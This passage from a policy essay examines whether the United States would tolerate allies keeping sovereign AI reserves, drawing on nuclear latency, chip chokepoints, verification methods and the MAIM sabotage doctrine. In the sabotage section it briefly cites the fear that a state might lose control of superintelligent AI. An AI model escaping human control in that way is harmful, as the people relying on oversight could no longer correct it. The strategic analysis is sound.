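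Congress may be about to weaken that option. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would impose sweeping restrictions on ASML's business in China. The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could stop ASML doing any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) describes a parliament united behind the company as an important vote in Congress approaches. The outcome will be better evidence than the 2023 talks, because this time the Dutch are resisting openly.

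Leicht and Brookings draw other conclusions from the same facts. Leicht would use chokepoints more narrowly, as a "coercion shield" for a frontier project. If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, the coalition would withhold lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory. The threat would also fall on Nvidia, which needs those inputs to stay in business and has more influence with the administration than AI developers do. Brookings opposes using chokepoints as pressure at all, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It would rather make the mutual dependence more visible and better organised, so that it encourages restraint.

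Leicht's aim looks the most achievable, because he asks Washington only to keep selling chips it already sells. This is deterrence, which scholars distinguish from compellence, the usually harder task of changing an existing situation. Ward-Jackson's coalition would be trying to deter a cutoff while it had access, but after a cutoff it would have to compel Washington to restore access. An AI reserve would help with both, because a coalition that could do without American models for some months could hold out longer in a contest of embargoes.

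The hardest problem is that the states with the best chokepoints are the least free to use them. Withholding new lithography machines would take time to have an effect, because existing chip factories would keep running as long as they got parts and service. Withholding memory would affect new AI chips much sooner, but South Korea holds most of that leverage and depends on American troops. Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join a coalition against American wishes.

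### Why a leader might tolerate it

The argument that a dominant state would tolerate AI latency can use the inequality for preventive attacks, e × q × C > K, with a powerful AI model in place of the bomb. A middle power relying on this argument has to believe that q, the chance of a sprint, is low because the leader can see it is only hedging, and that C is low because even a sprint would do bearable harm. It also has to believe that intervention would be expensive, which raises K, and might provoke the programme it was meant to prevent. Each of these beliefs is open to dispute.

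### Telling a hedge from a sprint

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium and compare a stock of plutonium with the 8 kilograms that count as one bomb's worth. AI has no comparable threshold. The Modern War Institute notes that Americans realised how far Chinese developers had come only when they saw DeepSeek's cheap models, and it expects governments to recognise superintelligence only gradually, after arguing about it. Several governments have used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, but this is not an equivalent measure, because Anthropic has trained some very strong models without crossing it.

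AI latency also looks like a slow attempt to build advanced AI. A nuclear hedger can run enrichment plants for decades without building a warhead, but the permanent laboratory that Ward-Jackson and McBride propose would train and adapt models continuously, with the same people and methods it would use in a crisis. An observer would have to judge the state's intent from the pace of the work.

No inspectorate monitors this work, and creating one would be harder than the nuclear precedent suggests. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). States accepted IAEA inspectors because nuclear plants were separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a visit to a power station revealed little about a country's conventional military strength. AI is used throughout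 both. To verify a model's purpose, an inspector might have to see its algorithms, its training data and the systems that use it. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" of arms control, where verifying an agreement would expose secrets that matter more than the agreement itself.

One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or safety protocols. This might help rivals agree on limits for weapons, but it would not help Washington tell whether a civilian laboratory in Paris was hedging or sprinting, because both activities would be civilian.

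Chips can at least be counted. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He proposes an international registry that gives every advanced chip an ID number, random audits to check that each chip is where it should be, and eventually features on the chips themselves. Countries that refused inspection would be barred from importing the chips. For data centres, he suggests that an auditor could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run.

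| Method | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and random audits | How many advanced chips a state has, and where | What the chips are doing |
| Puzzles sent to random chips | Whether a chip is busy | The content of the work |
| Usage reports and data-centre inspections | Large training runs | Short runs that use better methods |
| Tests of finished models | What a model can do | Anything still in training |

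The number of chips a state has sets an upper limit on what it could train. At the pace of Large 4's training, Mistral's 4,000 chips would need about seven months to reach 10^26 operations. But this limit becomes less informative every year, because better methods produce stronger models with the same chips. Belfield acknowledged that large algorithmic improvements would weaken his proposals, which assume that progress will keep depending mainly on more computing power.

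The leader can probably monitor its allies well enough. Most of their advanced chips come from American companies, some under export licences, and many of their services run on American clouds. Nobody could hide a project the size of Leicht's, with 3 million chips. Monitoring would miss a small laboratory with unusually good methods, and a latent state would want that kind of laboratory.

### Whether the loss stays bearable

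How much a leader minds other states hedging depends on what it wants from AI. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, describes three views that compete in both Washington and Beijing. Officials who think AI will decide wars want to keep the best models among a trusted few and worry that third countries will let the models leak. Officials who see AI as a commodity like oil want to sell as much as possible, and Leicht reads the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan this way. Others want to sell on conditions that draw buyers into their camp.

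Under the commercial view, a latent ally is at worst a customer that buys a little less. Under the military view, the leader's tolerance depends on whether it fears falling behind or fears the spread of a dangerous ability. A model a year behind does not threaten the leader's position. But the level of ability a model needs to help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid is roughly fixed, and every year a smaller programme can reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the weights of such models from terrorists and to track AI chips as they track nuclear material. A government that followed their advice would care more about whether an ally could protect its weights from theft than about how far behind the ally was.

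Japan reassured others by accepting inspectors and doing no known work on warheads. A middle power hedging on AI could show similar restraint by promising not to publish the weights of any model above an agreed level of danger, and by showing that its data centres were secure. The promise would make the cheap shared model that Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose less valuable, because part of its value is that anyone can use it.

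### What it would cost to stop a hedger

Chip controls are the leader's easiest tool to use because they don't require bombing anything or catching anyone breaking a promise. Leicht observes that the legal powers exist, there are enough American buyers to absorb the chips, and the supply runs through one American company. Brookings expects Washington to respond to an independent coalition with licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter rules in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security relationships. AI developers can also add their own restrictions. According to Leicht, Anthropic already limits the use of its strongest models for developing rival frontier models.

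These tools have more drawbacks for Washington than are obvious. Nvidia wants many buyers and has helped persuade the administration to keep selling some chips to China. American officials also fear that an embargo on China would speed up China's own chip industry. Allies have no comparable industry to speed up, so Leicht thinks Washington could end up selling chips to China while refusing them to its allies. He expects an allied project to be safest while Americans think it is hopeless, and most at risk once it begins to succeed. This is roughly the reverse of the nuclear pattern, in which a state was easiest to stop early.

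The leader can also make offers. If the United States promised Britain large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse them for the sake of a coalition. Macron's talks about "trusted partners" at the G7 pointed towards similar arrangements. A country that accepts may be using latency as Volpe describes it, trading an unfinished programme for something it wanted more. The remaining members would have a smaller coalition with fewer chokepoints. Leicht therefore proposes that members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance.

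Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the AI supply chain from minerals to models, gives Washington a standing way to make such offers. Japan and South Korea joined early. In June, IANS reported in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) that Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands had signed, and that Washington was committing $50 million in foreign assistance. The European Union joined later that month, after France had at first objected. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco in early December, and questions how they will finance and monitor a proposed $250 million fund. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of any serious AI programme. Members mainly hope for good standing with the government that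 licenses the chips.

In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed a related American statement on AI. According to the draft, signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment, and governments could not combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." In *Pax Silica*, Stanciuc (2026) reads this as a demand to choose between the United States and China, which had founded a rival AI organisation with 29 members in July. Brookings notes that the draft never names China. The wording could also cover a group of allies building a shared reserve. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so the draft shows only what some officials were considering. Membership has so far given the Netherlands little protection. It signed in June and spent November fighting an American bill aimed at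 its most important company.

Security guarantees are the leader's strongest tool and the most dangerous to use. The threat to withdraw them stopped South Korea's bomb program, and in 2023 the mention of Ukraine seems to have added to the pressure on the Dutch. Risking an alliance over a second-rate AI model would be strange, and most governments would not expect Washington to do it. But American officials would not need to threaten the alliance openly, because Japan, Poland and South Korea already consider how Washington will view any independent step before they take it.

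### Sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, describes a harsher response. They argue that a state about to gain sole control of superintelligent AI would endanger every other state, either because it would dominate them or because it might lose control of the system. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and the expectation of sabotage should deter any state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

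Their ladder of measures starts with spying on developers, then moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They think defence is impractical, since burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building one on the surface and would leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that rivals make the ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was obeying the rules.

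The comparison with mutual destruction is misleading in one respect, because MAIM relies on threatening to strike first at a programme that has attacked nobody, rather than to retaliate for an attack. That makes it closer to Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor, and it shares the problems of preventive war. The attacker has to know when the other side is near the line, and the Modern War Institute gives good reasons to think it will not. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspection, but Vaynman and Volpe's argument about the dead zone makes that doubtful.

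James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, questions the fear behind the theory. He argues that even a large lead in AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival or disarm it in a first strike, because the defender has decoys, spare delivery systems and other ways to respond, and the attacker could not rehearse. If he is right, a state that falls behind can survive, and sabotage is harder to justify. Karl Mueller of RAND replies, in effect, that what leaders believe matters more than what is true. Mueller also points out in his chapter that some methods of attack are cheap and hard to trace. A cheap attack may be worth trying even with a small chance of success, and a victim that does not know who attacked it cannot threaten to retaliate.

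MAIM concerns superpowers, and a latent state would not be seeking a monopoly, so its data centres ought to count as the "acceptable use" that rivals are supposed to leave alone. But if sabotage is as easy as Mueller describes, weaker states are exposed to it too. If a leader could spoil an ally's training run undetected, K would be close to zero, and even a small q might justify doing it. Training runs are unpredictable enough for a disappointing result to look like bad luck. There is no public evidence of one ally doing this to another, and discovery would badly damage the alliance. A middle power should still plan its security with its allies' intelligence services in mind.

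### Whether pressure would backfire

Suppose the chance that a state builds the model the leader fears is q without pressure and r with it. Pressure is worthwhile for the leader only if (q − r) × C > K. If C is 100, K is 5 and pressure lowers the chance from 20 per cent to 5, the left side is 15 and pressure is worthwhile. If pressure instead raises the chance to 40 per cent, the leader loses however small K is.

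The June order supplies a little evidence. It turned Leicht from a sceptic of national frontier projects into someone willing to estimate the cost of one, and it led France to move its civil service to a tool built on Mistral's models. European governments were angry about the order, but they have not yet spent as if they expected another. In February 2025 the European Commission hoped to put €20 billion into its AI "gigafactories", according to Brookings, but the tender it opened six weeks after the order offered up to €10 billion of public money.

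A cutoff also affects what a state can do. When Washington refused Brazil enrichment technology, Brazil could develop its own in secret. A state without chips cannot do the same with AI, because it cannot make the chips. So blocking models while still selling chips is the policy most likely to produce a new competitor, because it gives allies a reason to build their own models and leaves them the means to do so. Blocking both would anger allies more but slow them down. A leader might therefore conclude that it must restrict chips if it restricts models, which would leave hedgers worse off.

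### Allies, non-aligned states and rivals

The same programme would meet different treatment depending on who ran it.

| Hedging state | What an American government would fear most | Its likeliest response |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | Theft of weights, lost sales | Offers of access, licence conditions |
| Non-aligned state | Chips or models reaching China | Limits on chips, demands for exclusive partnership |
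| Rival | Loss of its lead, attacks on its networks | Chip embargo, espionage, possibly sabotage |

An ally with a small, open programme has a good chance of being left alone. A rival would get little credit for stopping short of the frontier, since Washington would probably suspect it of hiding more advanced work.

Non-aligned states have the most room to manoeuvre and the least certain supply. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", though South Korea is also an American ally. It finds that they delay commitments, side with one power on some issues only, and try to mediate between competing sets of rules. Great powers cannot easily check each other's AI systems, so Tran thinks a trusted third country could gain influence by testing and certifying them. The leaders might want such a service to exist, which would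 make it a better asset than a reserve model in that respect. It would work only if both powers accepted the country doing the testing. The exclusivity in the draft Pax Silica letter would make that harder, and this may become a problem for Kazakhstan, which has joined both the American and the Chinese groups.

In 2025 Leicht thought China had no realistic way to restrict exports, because it was behind in both chips and models, and that it might instead win influence by spreading cheap open models. That policy suits hedgers, since China cannot recall a published model. If China took the lead, it might keep its best models at home. It could not threaten to withdraw protection from Germany or Japan, because it gives them none, but its dispute with the Netherlands over the chipmaker Nexperia showed that it has other ways to apply pressure. With China ahead, the United States would have good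 reason to help its allies build models, much as it ignored Israel's bomb. A middle power's freedom to hedge may depend on which superpower is ahead, and that freedom could change within a year or two.

### Harm that nobody intended

All of this assumes that the leader considers the hedging state before acting. Leicht believes that the officials who cut off Fable 5 in June did not seriously consider the effect on allies, who were "mere collateral damage" of a domestic dispute. A threat cannot deter a decision if the people making it never consider the threatened consequence. Fuhrmann's comparison of Belgium and Argentina made a similar point, that nuclear latency influences others only if they notice it.

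Indifference can harm a state even without a government order. For example, Nvidia may supply its largest American customers first. The remedies are closer to lobbying than deterrence. A state can arrange for someone in Washington to lose money or face complaints when the state's access stops, which is the role Leicht gives Nvidia. It can also ask for a rule that exempts named allies from emergency orders, so that officials acting quickly don't overlook them. If those fail, a reserve is still useful as insurance, because a fallback model works whatever the reason for the cutoff.

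A leader that considers a foreign programme hopeless is unlikely to try to stop it, so a government that wants to keep a reserve might do well not to boast about it. But the reserve can serve as a threat only if it is public and taken seriously.

### Many states building at once

Fuhrmann reports that American intelligence agencies warned in 1981 that the spread of latent nuclear states "could initiate a process of destabilizing counter-actions". One such reaction is an arms race between rivals. AI hedgers have less reason to race each other, because a Canadian model does not endanger Japan. But if an American order cut off all foreign users, the hedgers would all activate their reserves at the same time.

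They would then compete for the same computing and engineers. Leicht's project would depend on rented computing until its own data centres opened, and he notes that Anthropic alone pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster from xAI. Several governments bidding at once would push prices up, and much of the capacity for rent belongs to American companies that might be under the same order. Each government would also try to hire from the same small group of engineers. A plan that looks adequate for one country may therefore fail if five others have made it too. Chips already in the country and staff already on the payroll are the parts of a reserve that would still be available.

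Rushing would also make the models worse. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. A ministry that had to replace its AI systems within weeks would be tempted to skip the tests that Britain's AI Security Institute runs over a longer period, and to put weights on servers that were not yet secure enough. Theft from a hastily built project is among the things an American government focused on security would fear most. It might ignore a single allied laboratory for years but stop selling chips to six of them if they all started large training runs in the same month.
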